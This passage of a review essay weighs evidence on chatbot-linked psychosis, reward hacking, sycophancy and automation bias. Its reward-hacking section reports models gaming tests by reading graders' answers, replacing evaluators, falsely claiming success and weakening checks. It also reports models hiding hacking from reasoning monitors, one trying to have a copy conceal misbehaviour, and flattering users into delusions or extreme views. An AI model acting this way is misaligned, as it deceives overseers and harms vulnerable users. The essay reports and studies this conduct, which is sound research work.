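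The Vanderbilt team sorted its 73 patients into three groups. In 28, chatbot use seemed to have worsened the psychosis. Another 28 had delusions about AI but no record of using a chatbot, and 17 had used one harmlessly, for instance to look up recipes. In the first group, 17 patients (61%) were in their first psychotic episode, compared with 29% of those who only had delusions about AI and 18% of those who had used a chatbot harmlessly.

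Most patients with a first psychotic episode had already had contact with psychiatry. Of the same 28 patients, 25 had taken psychiatric medication before and 16 had already been in a psychiatric hospital. The raters judged that the chatbot had amplified existing symptoms in 18 cases (64%), become the object of the delusion in six, and triggered symptoms in a previously healthy person in only three.

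Bergson and colleagues point out that 24 of the 28 cases (86%) date from after May 2024, when OpenAI released GPT-4o, a model notorious for flattery. The figure is less striking than it looks because about 57% of the study period fell after that release, so more than half the cases would be expected there even at a steady rate. Many more people were also using chatbots by then, and doctors had begun to hear about the problem. Only 15 of the 28 records mention ChatGPT by name, and the paper does not report which version those patients used.

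Both counts are probably too low. Danish psychiatrists do not routinely ask about chatbots, so chatbots appear in the notes mostly when a patient happened to bring them up. The student with the stock market delusion told hospital staff that some of his ideas had developed while he was writing to ChatGPT, but nobody asked him more about it. His doctors understood ChatGPT's role only when they read the chat log months later. Doctors can also make the opposite mistake and blame a chatbot that made no difference.

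Neither study can give a rate of harm among users, because nobody knows how many of the patients used chatbots. If a tenth did, the Vanderbilt rate among users would be ten times higher, at 0.13%. Bergson and colleagues think their 0.013% "converges" with OpenAI's estimate that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. But OpenAI counted users with possible signs of illness, whatever the cause, while the Vanderbilt team counted patients whose chatbot use seemed to have made them worse. With 800 million weekly users, 0.07% comes to 560,000 people. Roughly 0.3% of people worldwide have schizophrenia, so OpenAI would see hundreds of thousands of such users even if ChatGPT had no effect on anybody's mental health.

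### How chatbots answer a deluded user

Researchers can test how a chatbot responds to a deluded user without putting a patient at risk. In 2025, Østergaard posed as a man on the edge of mania, and ChatGPT wrote him a pitch for a cryptocurrency whose value would follow the planets. *The Psychogenic Machine* (Au Yeung, Dalmasso and colleagues, 2025) tests chatbots more systematically, using 16 scripted conversations of 12 messages each. In each script, the user drifts from loneliness or curiosity into a delusion and then asks for help in acting on it. Another AI model scored the replies of eight chatbots from 0 (challenges the delusion) to 2 (validates or amplifies it), and the average was 0.91. In about 40% of conversations the chatbot never suggested that the user seek help. Results were worse when the user only hinted at the delusion.

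In *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*, Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues (2026) used a script that unfolds more slowly. They sent 15 models the same 30 messages, one for each day of a month, from an isolated, sleepless man who becomes steadily more suspicious of technology, including the chatbot. Four trained psychology students rated whether each reply treated his state as a possible mental health problem. Four of the models were tested in both studies.

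| Model | Average score for confirming delusions (Au Yeung and colleagues) | First day that replies treated his state as clinical (Sterna and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.26 | never |
| GPT-4o | 1.08 | day 22 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.26 | never |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.34 | never |

Claude Sonnet 4 scored best of the eight models in the short test but was among the four worst of 15 in the long one. The two studies measured different things, since a model can dispute a claim without recognising an illness. Still, a developer who ran only the short test could have released Sonnet 4 with far too much confidence.

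Newer models generally did better on the long script, but in different ways. Claude Opus 4.5 treated the man's state as clinical from day 5 and advised him to step away from the chatbot on 23 of the 30 days. GPT-5.1 Instant treated it as clinical from day 7 and offered plenty of comfort, but never suggested that he take a break from the chatbot. Claude Haiku 4.5 recommended that he stop using it as early as day 3, when he had reported only mild oddities. Sterna and colleagues count that as a fault too, because it treats ordinary strangeness as an illness. Each model had just one conversation, so small differences between them mean little.

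These tests establish that several widely used chatbots went along with delusions, but because they involve no patients, they cannot show that this makes anyone more ill. *DelusionEval* (2026) notes that none of the earlier tests it surveys used real conversations either. *AI Psychosis* (2026) comes a little closer to the effect on users by following delusion-related language over a conversation, though language is only a stand-in for belief. This language escalated substantially less when the researchers adjusted the chatbot's replies to the amount of it in the user's messages.

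### Whether these people would have fallen ill anyway

Sceptics can argue that the patients would have become psychotic anyway and that the chatbot only supplied the subject matter, as radio and television did for earlier generations. The Vanderbilt records partly support this. The number of patients who had delusions about AI but no recorded chatbot use was the same as the number whose psychosis a chatbot seemed to worsen, so people can evidently develop delusions about AI without talking to it. In most cases of apparent harm, the symptoms came first.

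Early psychosis could also be what leads people to use chatbots heavily, since people at that stage tend to withdraw from others and look for hidden meanings, which might well lead them to spend long nights with a chatbot. Even the high share of first episodes could arise without chatbots causing psychosis. Doctors may take a fuller history from someone who is psychotic for the first time, and so be more likely to record that the patient uses ChatGPT.

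Unlike a radio, a chatbot can answer questions. The Danish student's log contains weeks of replies in which ChatGPT encouraged him and connected his ideas to the news, and he had given it his diary before his family saw any change in him. One log is not conclusive, but this one suggests that the chatbot contributed more than a theme for his delusions.

The sceptical argument is also mainly about who becomes ill. Someone who would have become psychotic anyway can still come to harm if a chatbot encourages him to stop his medication or hide his ideas from his family. Sterna and colleagues cite research showing that psychotherapy before a first episode can substantially reduce the number of people who develop full psychosis, so anything that delays treatment could be harmful. On present evidence, the sceptics may well be right about how most of these illnesses began, but they have a much weaker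 case that chatbots did not make any of them worse.

### What would settle it

Little of the research so far could answer the question. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (Diel, Torous and colleagues, 2026) included 119 articles. Seven dealt mainly with psychosis, and the review describes that category as heavily conceptual.

Bergson and colleagues want studies that follow patients forward in time and include their chat logs. A log would show whether a strange belief appeared before or after the chatbot began to endorse it. Researchers would also need a comparison group with similar early symptoms and little or no chatbot use to estimate what would have happened without the chatbot.

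Researchers could also study what happens when a company updates its chatbot. An update changes the chatbot for millions of people at once, for reasons unrelated to any one user's health. If a chatbot's agreement makes psychosis worse, relapses among its heavy users should rise after an update that makes it more flattering and fall after one that makes it less flattering, while relapses among users of rival chatbots should stay the same. To test this, researchers would have to link medical records to usage data, which the companies hold.

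A randomised trial would provide the most convincing evidence. Researchers could give half of a group of existing users a version of the chatbot that questions delusional ideas and leave the others with the standard one, since no ethics committee would let them assign patients to a flattering chatbot. The trial would have to be large. If 30% of people with a recent psychosis relapsed within a year and the more careful chatbot cut this to 25% (both figures are invented), the researchers would need about 1,250 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

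### Scoring the forecast

Østergaard was probably right about the direction of the effect. He expected chatbots to feed delusions, and doctors in two countries have since recorded patients in whom this seems to have happened. His prediction is not confirmed, because Aarhus University's *New research*, the announcement of the Danish study, acknowledges that the study does not demonstrate a direct causal link, and the Vanderbilt study does not demonstrate one either. Even if he was right about delusions, it does not follow that chatbots harm psychiatric patients on balance, given how many of the Danish patients seemed to benefit.

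He was less accurate about the mechanism. Paranoia about an opaque machine fits the six Vanderbilt patients who had delusions about the chatbot. But three times as many had existing symptoms that it amplified, and the chatbot's tendency to agree with users explains those cases better. The lifelike quality of the conversation probably matters too, because praise means more when it seems to come from a person. A developer following the 2023 editorial would have reminded users that they were talking to a machine and explained how it worked, but neither measure would have stopped the chatbot from telling users that their delusions were true.

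It is harder to judge whether the prediction identified the right population, because "prone to psychosis" can describe anyone who later becomes psychotic. If it means people with some psychiatric history, most of the Vanderbilt patients qualify, but the student and Allan Brooks do not. The phrase also gives little practical guidance. Østergaard has since advised people who know they are vulnerable to psychotic or bipolar disorder to be very careful with chatbots, but many of the patients in a first episode would have had no reason to think this applied to them.

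His prediction cannot be scored on size because he gave no number. The made-up version suggested earlier, that at least one in every thousand regular users with a history of psychosis would relapse by August 2025, would still be undecided. The Danish records run to June 2025 and include 11 patients with worsened delusions, but nobody counted how many of the 54,000 patients had a history of psychosis and used a chatbot regularly.

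## The economics of incentives, reward hacking and flattery

Østergaard's editorial apparently left out the tendency of chatbots to agree with their users, but someone who knew the management literature might have thought of it. In 1975 the management scholar Steven Kerr collected examples of organisations that reward one behaviour while hoping for another. The updated version, *On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B* (Kerr, 1995), describes an insurance company that judged the accuracy of its claims staff by counting complaints and returned cheques. Underpaid customers complained but overpaid customers usually kept quiet, so new staff soon learned the rule "When in doubt, pay it out!" Kerr also observed that companies hope to hear bad news early, but often reward staff for agreeing with the boss and for reporting good news "whether it's true or not".

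Developers train language models by rewarding outputs that score well on some measure, so findings about rewards should be relevant to these models. The findings suggest two harms, reward hacking and sycophancy. Reward hacking means scoring well on the measure used in training or testing without doing what the measure was meant to capture. Sycophancy is a harm one would expect when the measure is somebody's approval.

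### Paying for what can be measured

The economist Charles Goodhart remarked in 1975 that a statistical pattern tends to break down once a government relies on it to control the economy. A year later, the psychologist Donald Campbell argued that the more people use a social indicator to make decisions, the more prone it becomes to corruption and the more it distorts what it was meant to monitor. Goodhart's law is now usually quoted in a later wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Goodhart's and Campbell's laws are rules of thumb that don't specify when the damage should be large or small.

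Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, worked out such conditions for an employer and a worker with several tasks. Their model assumes that:

- the worker decides how to divide effort among the tasks, and more effort on one usually makes effort on the others more costly;
- the employer has a noisy measure of some tasks and no measure of others;
- pay consists of a fixed wage plus a bonus proportional to the measures;
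- the worker dislikes risk and the employer is indifferent to it;
- the worker will do a certain amount for the fixed wage alone, divided however the employer likes.

Suppose a teacher is content to work 8 hours a day for a salary, and working $T$ hours causes fatigue she would pay $(T-8)^2/2$ to avoid. She spends $t_1$ hours encouraging curiosity, which nobody can measure, and $t_2$ hours teaching exam skills, and her work is worth $10\sqrt{t_1 t_2}$ to the school. On a salary, she divides the day evenly and produces $10\sqrt{4 \times 4} = 40$. The school then offers a bonus of 2 for every hour spent on exam skills. Moving an hour from curiosity to exam skills earns her 2 for no extra work, so she moves all her hours. She also lengthens her day to 10 hours, the point where the added fatigue per hour offsets the bonus. She now works longer, but her work is worth $10\sqrt{0 \times 10} = 0$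 to the school.

Even a bonus of 0.01 would have made the lessons just as bad. The case is extreme because the two kinds of effort are perfectly interchangeable and lessons without any curiosity are worthless. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that under those conditions the best contract is a fixed wage, even if the worker does not mind risk.

A milder case is more informative. If the employer can measure one task perfectly and the other not at all, the best bonus is

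$$a = v_1 - s\,v_2,$$

where $v_1$ and $v_2$ are the values of a little more effort on the measured and unmeasured tasks, and $s$ is how much unmeasured effort each unit of measured effort displaces. With $v_1 = 10$ and $s = 0.5$, the bonus should be 5 if the unmeasured task is worth 10, zero if it is worth 20, and negative if it is worth 30. Noise in the measure shrinks the bonus towards zero. But if the tasks support each other, $s$ is negative and the employer should pay more than 10. The theory therefore predicts harm only where the measured task competes with something valuable that goes unmeasured.

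Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory is mainly about neglect. The teacher in their example does real work of the wrong kind, whereas most of the AI behaviour that people call reward hacking is closer to fraud. They deal with fraud in footnotes. In one, they mention a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, who was caught in 1989 giving her geography students answers to a statewide test to improve her own performance rating. In another, they note that a measure the worker can manipulate creates much the same problem for the employer as a noisy one.

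### From contracts to reward functions

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, applied this work to AI well before chatbots were in wide use. They compare a reward function, the rule that scores an AI system's actions, to an employment contract that cannot cover every situation. Designers, like people drafting contracts, fail to think of everything, stop when further effort no longer seems worthwhile, and leave out whatever they cannot measure. They conclude that misspecified rewards are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable". They also apply the advice about bonuses to AI. A designer can easily reward a self-driving car for arriving quickly, but not for making room for other drivers, so it may be better to reward speed less than one could.

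An AI system doesn't get tired or worry about its income, so part of the economists' model doesn't apply to it. The strong pressure to increase a measure that omits something valuable does apply. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also identify a difference that makes the problem worse for machines. Someone paid by the box to carry boxes across a room will walk around a vase that appears in her way, even if her contract doesn't mention vases, because she knows she would be blamed for breaking it. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes has no such reason to avoid the vase. Human contracts work as well as they do partly because law and custom fill in the gaps.

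Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) formalised the argument in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world, all of which draw on shared resources, but the AI's objective includes only some of them. The paper proves that if the optimisation converges, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum.

Their example is a recommendation system whose owner cares equally about advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity and community well-being. The squares of the four scores can add up to at most 100, and the system optimises only the first two. Suppose the scores start at 1, 1, 7 and 7, which gives the owner a total of 16. Shifting resources towards the first two helps at first, and the total could reach 20 with all four at 5. But the system keeps going until revenue and engagement are each at about 7.1 and diversity and well-being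 are at their minimum. If that minimum is zero, the total is about 14.1, lower than at the start.

The paper's stronger result, that the loss can be arbitrarily large, needs further conditions. The omitted attributes must be able to fall far enough, and gains in other attributes must not be able to offset that fall indefinitely. The result also assumes that nobody changes the objective. A person who revises it at intervals can end up better off, at least in theory.

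Economists deserve only part of the credit for the forecast, because anyone writing in 2018 also had direct evidence from games. In 2016 OpenAI reported that a system rewarded for points in a boat-racing game had learned to go in circles hitting targets without ever finishing the race. Applying the economic theory to language models was still a forecast, and few people pursued it. As late as 2025, *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* described the implications of incomplete contracts for these models as "underexplored".

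### How much optimisation is too much

Developers often train a language model against a reward model, a second model trained on people's choices between pairs of answers to predict which answer they would prefer. Since its predictions are imperfect, training the language model to score ever higher should eventually make the answers worse. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured when that happens. Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so the study used a large "gold" reward model in place of people and trained smaller reward models on its choices.

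The simplest method they studied is best-of-$n$ sampling, in which the language model writes $n$ answers and the reward model picks its favourite. The amount of optimisation is the KL divergence from the starting model, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. For best-of-$n$ it equals $\log n - (n-1)/n$. Writing $d$ for its square root, Gao and colleagues found that the true reward follows

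$$R(d) = d(a - bd).$$

With $a = 2$ and $b = 0.25$ (invented values), the reward rises to a peak and falls back to zero:

| $d$ | KL divergence | Answers to choose from | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | about 150 | 3 |
| 4 | 16 | about 24 million | 4 |
| 6 | 36 | about $10^{16}$ | 3 |
| 8 | 64 | about $10^{28}$ | 0 |

Nobody would reach the peak by best-of-$n$ sampling with a reward model this good. If the reward model were worse, with $b = 1$, the peak would come at $d = 1$, which corresponds to picking the highest-scoring of about six answers.

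Part of the loss comes from luck. If a reward model's errors vary as much as the quality of the answers, an answer that scores 2 points above average will be only about 1 point above average in true quality. Gao and colleagues show that this kind of noise would slow the gains but never reverse them. Since the true reward did fall, the reward model's errors must also have been larger or more systematic on the unusual answers that optimisation finds.

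The researchers chose the formula using values of $n$ up to 1,000, and it still held when they tested it up to 60,000. Few forecasts in this field have had such a clean advance test, although this one predicted a score given by another model, not a harm to anyone. Reinforcement learning, which adjusts the language model itself, followed a slightly different formula, $d(a - b\log d)$. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same rise and fall with training methods that use no separate reward model.

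More human feedback helps surprisingly little. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) finds that the achievable improvement grows roughly as $\sqrt{\min(\log M, K)}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons people have made and $K$ is the KL divergence allowed. Going from 30,000 comparisons to 300,000 would raise the achievable improvement by only about a tenth. The paper recommends letting $K$ grow in line with $\log M$ and no faster. This is close to Holmstrom and Milgrom's advice that employers hold back on rewarding a measure when it leaves out too much.

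### Reward hacking in current models

By 2025 evaluators were regularly catching the most advanced models reward hacking. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, describes its tests of OpenAI's o3. In one test, o3 had to write a fast program for a graphics processor. It wrote code that searched the grader's memory for the correct answer, returned that answer, and disabled the step that made the timing accurate. In another test, it replaced the evaluator with a version that always awarded full marks.

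These hacks were not misunderstandings of the task. METR asked o3 ten times whether its plan for the graphics program was what the user intended, and it answered no every time. Instructions against hacking also made little difference. On a different task, o3 planned to hack in 80% of runs under the original instructions, 80% when told not to cheat, and 95% when told to use only methods the designer probably intended. With 20 runs for each wording, the differences could easily be chance.

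Rates of reward hacking depend heavily on the task. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) tested agents on tasks that require software tools. Rogero's overview for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), collects results from several evaluators. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's report on its Claude Mythos Preview model, gives rates on coding problems that have no honest solution.

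| Model | Test | How often it hacked | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | Varied software tasks | 0.7% of runs | METR |
| o3 | One AI research task | every run | METR |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Tasks with software tools | 0% | *Reward Hacking Benchmark* |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | Tasks with software tools | 13.9% | *Reward Hacking Benchmark* |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Early version of MirrorCode | about 80% of attempts | Rogero |
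| Claude Opus 4.6 | Impossible coding problems | 45% | *Reward Hacking* |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Impossible coding problems | 37.5% | *Reward Hacking* |
| Claude Opus 4.8 Max | SWE-bench Pro | 63% of successful solutions | Rogero |

The last figure comes from the coding company Cursor, which used another AI model to judge whether the tested model had looked up each solution or worked it out. The rows measure different things, so they can't be used to rank the models, but they show how misleading a single rate would be. METR found hacking more than 43 times as common on its AI research tasks as on its general software tasks, and suggests this may be because the model could read the whole scoring program on the research tasks. That would fit the economic account, since a worker who knows exactly how a bonus is calculated can exploit it more easily.

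Cheating can also make it impossible to measure a model's abilities reliably. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that it completes half the time. The estimate was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and over 270 hours if it counted as success. METR considered neither figure robust. OpenAI acknowledged "instances of the model cheating on tasks and fabricating research results" in its report, as quoted by R&D World.

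In 2025 METR described the cheating it had seen as "relatively benign (if annoying)", but a more serious case has since been reported. According to Rogero, OpenAI models broke out onto the internet in July 2026 and attacked several victims, including Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and tests, apparently to cheat on tests they had been given. Ordinary users see milder versions. The research organisation Transluce examined real coding sessions for models that falsely claimed success or weakened the checks on their work, and rated nearly 2% of the sessions as severe.

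The economic forecast was right about the direction, but the people in METR's tests behaved much better than economists might have expected. METR paid them for high scores and knows of only one who cheated in the way the models do. People had easier ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late, and a few did. Still, the comparison supports Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's point about the vase. A theory built to explain human misconduct described the models better than the people, probably because custom and reputation restrained the people.

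### Approval as the measure

The same theory predicts flattery when the measure is approval. The economist Canice Prendergast formalised this in *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (1993). If a manager judges a subordinate's report by comparing it with her own impression, the subordinate benefits from reporting what he thinks she already believes. Prendergast's model requires that he can guess her opinion, and chatbot users often state theirs in the conversation.

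Evidence from medicine and education suggests that people can approve of things that are not good for them. *The Cost of Satisfaction* (Fenton et al., 2012) followed about 52,000 American adults. The quarter who were most satisfied with their doctors spent about 9% more on health care than the least satisfied quarter and had a 26% higher risk of death, after adjustment for health and other characteristics. The adjustment may have been incomplete, since seriously ill people see their doctors more often and may come to appreciate them more.

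Carrell and West's *Does Professor Quality Matter?* (2010) is better evidence because the US Air Force Academy assigns students to professors at random. Professors whose students did well in an introductory course tended to get higher ratings, but those students later did worse in more advanced courses. The students were rating what they could see at the time, much as someone does when comparing two chatbot answers.

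The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra made the prediction for AI in 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, in *Why AI alignment could be hard with modern deep learning*. She compared AI developers to an eight-year-old who has inherited an enormous company and must hire an adult to run it. Some applicants are sycophants, who will do whatever makes the child happy in the short term. Economists call this a principal-agent problem. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma and colleagues found part of the cause in the training data, where agreement with the user's stated views was among the features that best predicted which answer people preferred.

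The best-known case came on 25 April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Users soon noticed that it praised terrible ideas and encouraged angry or impulsive ones, and OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. Its explanation, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, describes a problem much like those Kerr described. The company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the main reward signal that had kept sycophancy in check. The update did well in the usual tests, and users in a trial liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update anyway.

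This episode only approximates a clean experiment on rewarding approval, because OpenAI had made several changes at once, including to how the model used its memory of earlier conversations, and believed that they might have caused the problem in combination. But the company identified user ratings as a likely contributor, and events followed the sequence the theory predicts.

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng et al., 2025) compared 11 models with human advisers and found that the models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often, including when users described deceiving or manipulating someone. In two pre-registered experiments with 1,604 participants, people who received flattering advice about a personal conflict became more convinced they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the flattering answers as better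 and were more willing to use that model again.

Rathje and colleagues found similar effects on political opinions in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (2025). Across three experiments with 3,285 people, short conversations with an agreeable chatbot made participants' views more extreme and made them more certain of those views, while a disagreeable chatbot had the opposite effect. Participants enjoyed the agreeable chatbot more and tended to see it as unbiased.

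These experiments establish a causal effect on what people believe and intend shortly after a conversation. No one has established such an effect for delusions. The experiments do not show whether friendships or political views suffer over months. Their most troubling result for developers is that users preferred the version that was worse for them, so collecting more ratings would reinforce the problem. A company that wants satisfied customers also has an incentive to offer that version.

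### What economics did not supply

Economists could have told a developer in 2018 that models would exploit gaps in their rewards, but not which gaps. The Greenville teacher is a fair precedent for o3 copying the grader's answers, but no theory of incentives predicted that several versions of ChatGPT would become fixated on goblins and gremlins. According to Rogero, OpenAI trained a reward model to give ChatGPT a "nerdy" personality, and the reward model happened to score answers higher if they mentioned mischievous creatures. Later models developed the fixation by learning from those answers.

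The theory also did not predict when hacking would appear, and seven years passed between Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's paper and METR's report. The evidence is mixed on whether hacking increases as models get better at optimising. The UK AI Security Institute's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model tested for cheating on cybersecurity tasks attempted it at least some of the time, with no clear trend by capability. Of the other studies that Rogero compares, two found more hacking in more capable models, though each found an exception in one developer's models. Another found less hacking in more capable models.

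Even within a single session, it is hard to predict when a model will start exploiting a loophole. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), agents played a series of games that contained a deliberate loophole. Two of the five models never used it. The other three often needed several games to find it, and once they had used it, they almost always used it again. All five could have passed a test that stopped after the first game. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) also found that coding models differ in whether they escalate, how often and how far.

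The largest gap concerns correction. In the multitask model, an employer changes the bonus and the worker adjusts, but AI models respond to correction in ways that economists had no reason to anticipate. The wording of an instruction sometimes matters a great deal. In a small replication, *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results*, o3 hacked in 10 out of 10 runs. Clearer instructions did not help, but a more situational one cut the number to 3. Blocking one hack may only lead the model to try another. When Alibaba's Qwen team blocked certain ways of reaching the code-hosting site GitHub, its agents tried other commands. Training a model to have a good character doesn't reliably prevent hacking. In *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), models that had received such training still learned to hack when they were later trained on coding tasks that rewarded it.

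Sycophancy has been somewhat easier to reduce. Anthropic reports that it "markedly improved" in Claude Sonnet 5 compared with Sonnet 4.6, though with a caveat about "wet blanket" responses. But a model can become less deferential in one respect and more so in another. Claude Mythos 5.1, according to Anthropic, more often follows instructions in the system prompt, which is written by whoever deploys the model, to assert things it knows to be false. This resembles the employee behaviour Kerr described of agreeing with the boss.

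One of the more successful remedies is "inoculation prompting", in which developers tell the model during training that reward hacking is acceptable. The model still hacks in training, but it is then following instructions, and this seems to stop the habit from spreading into other kinds of misbehaviour. The remedy could not have been predicted from the multitask model, where a worker's bonus depends on what she does and not on what she was told about it. Researchers do not fully understand why inoculation prompting works, and it has known gaps.

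Economics offers at least a warning about the more obvious remedy, penalising models whenever a monitor catches them, because people who are punished only when caught learn not to get caught. Rogero cites experiments in which models trained against a monitor of their written reasoning kept hacking but stopped writing about it. OpenAI told METR of incidents in which GPT-5.6 Sol tried to have another copy of itself conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR was somewhat reassured by how openly Sol misbehaved, since worse tendencies would probably have been visible too. If a future model appears to cheat much less, evaluators will have to find out whether it does cheat less or is better at hiding it.

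## Aviation psychology, over-reliance and loss of skill

The person responsible for catching a model that cheats or is wrong has often seen it succeed many times before. Psychologists began studying people in that position when engineers automated cockpits and industrial plants. Their work suggests that people who operate a reliable machine can become worse at noticing its mistakes and at doing the job without it.

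### The ironies of automation

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that engineers who want to remove the operator still leave the operator with the tasks they could not work out how to automate. These tasks are usually watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails. She wrote mainly about process plants, with some examples from the flight deck.

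Operators need manual skill to take over from an automated system, and that skill fades without practice. An experienced operator can move a process to a new level with a few smooth adjustments, while a novice overshoots and has to correct. After a long period of only monitoring, the experienced operator may have become a novice again. Something has probably gone wrong by the time an operator has to take over, so the job then requires more skill than usual.

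The operator also needs cognitive skill to work out what is wrong and what to do about it. People recall knowledge quickly only if they use it often, and they acquire this kind only by acting and seeing the results. The first people to supervise automated plants had learned by running them by hand, and Bainbridge worried that later generations would lack that experience. An operator also needs an up-to-date picture of the process. Some manual operators came in up to half an hour before their shift to build one, but someone responding to a sudden alarm has no time to do so.

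Monitoring an automated system is hard. Even highly motivated people can't keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. Engineers can add an alarm, but then someone has to notice if the alarm stops working. If they chose the computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, the operator is poorly placed to judge those decisions.

Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the process by hand for a short time in every shift or, if that isn't possible, giving them practice on a simulator. She concluded that the most successful automation may need the most spending on training, because its operators rarely have to step in.

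### Complacency, automation bias and pilots

In 1993 the psychologist Raja Parasuraman and colleagues had volunteers do several flight-like tasks at once, one of which was to watch an automated system for failures. Volunteers whose system had constant reliability missed many more failures than those whose system alternated between high and low reliability. Parasuraman called the problem complacency, meaning that people check an automated system less than they should. People monitored the system well when that was their only task, so complacency requires other work to compete for their attention.

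Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a system's output in place of other evidence. It can lead people to act on wrong advice, or to overlook a problem because the system did not flag it. Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey concluded in a 2010 review that both experts and novices are prone to it, and that training and instructions do not reliably prevent it.

Pilots' skills have not declined evenly. In 2014 Stephen Casner and colleagues had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with less and less automation. Their hand-flying was mostly intact, even among those who rarely practised it. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding on the next navigational step and recognising failed instruments. Bainbridge therefore seems to have been too pessimistic about manual skill in people who once learned it thoroughly, but her concerns about cognitive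 skill hold up better. Because the study tested 16 pilots and had no measurements from before they used automation, it is better evidence of which skills are weak than of how much they have declined.

AI assistants mostly take over cognitive work, so this research implies three harms. People will miss an assistant's errors, especially when it is usually right and they are busy. They will do worse without it than they did before they had it, or never learn the skill at all. They will also cope badly if it suddenly fails. These forecasts are mechanism transfer, since the loss of practice and attention happens in people, whatever the machine is. The European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy gave an early warning in 2019, when it advised caution about AI and deskilling, but it apparently did not say how much skill doctors might lose.

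### When the advice is wrong

*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews several of the best tests of the first forecast, which come from medicine. In one, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms using suggestions they believed came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists gave the right rating 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong, compared with 82% and 46% for the most experienced. Correct suggestions presumably improved both groups' accuracy, so these gaps overstate the damage from wrong ones. The error rate of 12 in 40 is also far higher than that of systems in clinical use, although users have less reason to check a system that makes fewer errors.

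In a smaller study, ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. When they worked without prompts, they found a median of 71% of the cancers that the AI had missed, but with prompts they found only 39%. The researchers deliberately included many cases that the AI had got wrong, so the drop may be a different size in ordinary screening.

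Training does not fully protect people from over-relying on AI. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. They worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT, which about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. Doctors randomly assigned to receive advice with serious errors in three of the cases reasoned significantly less well than those who received advice without errors. The trial had no untrained doctors and no group without ChatGPT, so it can't show whether the course helped or whether a flawed assistant is worse than none.

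The forecast that people would miss errors was right, but the explanation behind it may be too narrow. In another experiment that Sánchez describes, doctors did about as badly when the same wrong advice supposedly came from a human expert. Perhaps people defer to any source they trust, human or machine.

### Colonoscopy without the AI

In a colonoscopy, doctors examine the bowel with a camera and look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish clinics that in late 2021 introduced an AI system for spotting adenomas. The system was on or off depending on the date, so doctors kept doing some examinations without it. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of examinations in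 the three months before the AI was introduced, and in 22.4% of the examinations they did without AI in the three months afterwards.

In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors before, during and after their use of AI. The team counted examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 mm. Mori worked on both studies.

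| | Poland, experienced | Norway, experienced | Norway, less experienced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 28.4% | 28.3% | 31.9% |
| With AI | 25.3% | 26.7% | 39.5% |
| Without AI, after exposure | 22.4% | 27.2% | 36.3% |
| Odds of a find afterwards, relative to before (95% interval) | 0.69 (0.53–0.89) | 0.93 (0.76–1.12) | 1.03 (0.79–1.34) |

The Norwegian doctors did not measurably lose skill. The less experienced doctors seem to have improved, but three of the seven did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase, and all three had started with below-average detection rates. Adjusting for differences between doctors removes almost all of this apparent improvement.

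Neither study assigned doctors at random to use AI, and in the Polish one the mix of patients may also have changed. On 1 January 2022 Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme, which freed the clinics to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 before the clinics introduced AI to 1,382 afterwards. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex, but the new patients may still have had fewer adenomas to find.

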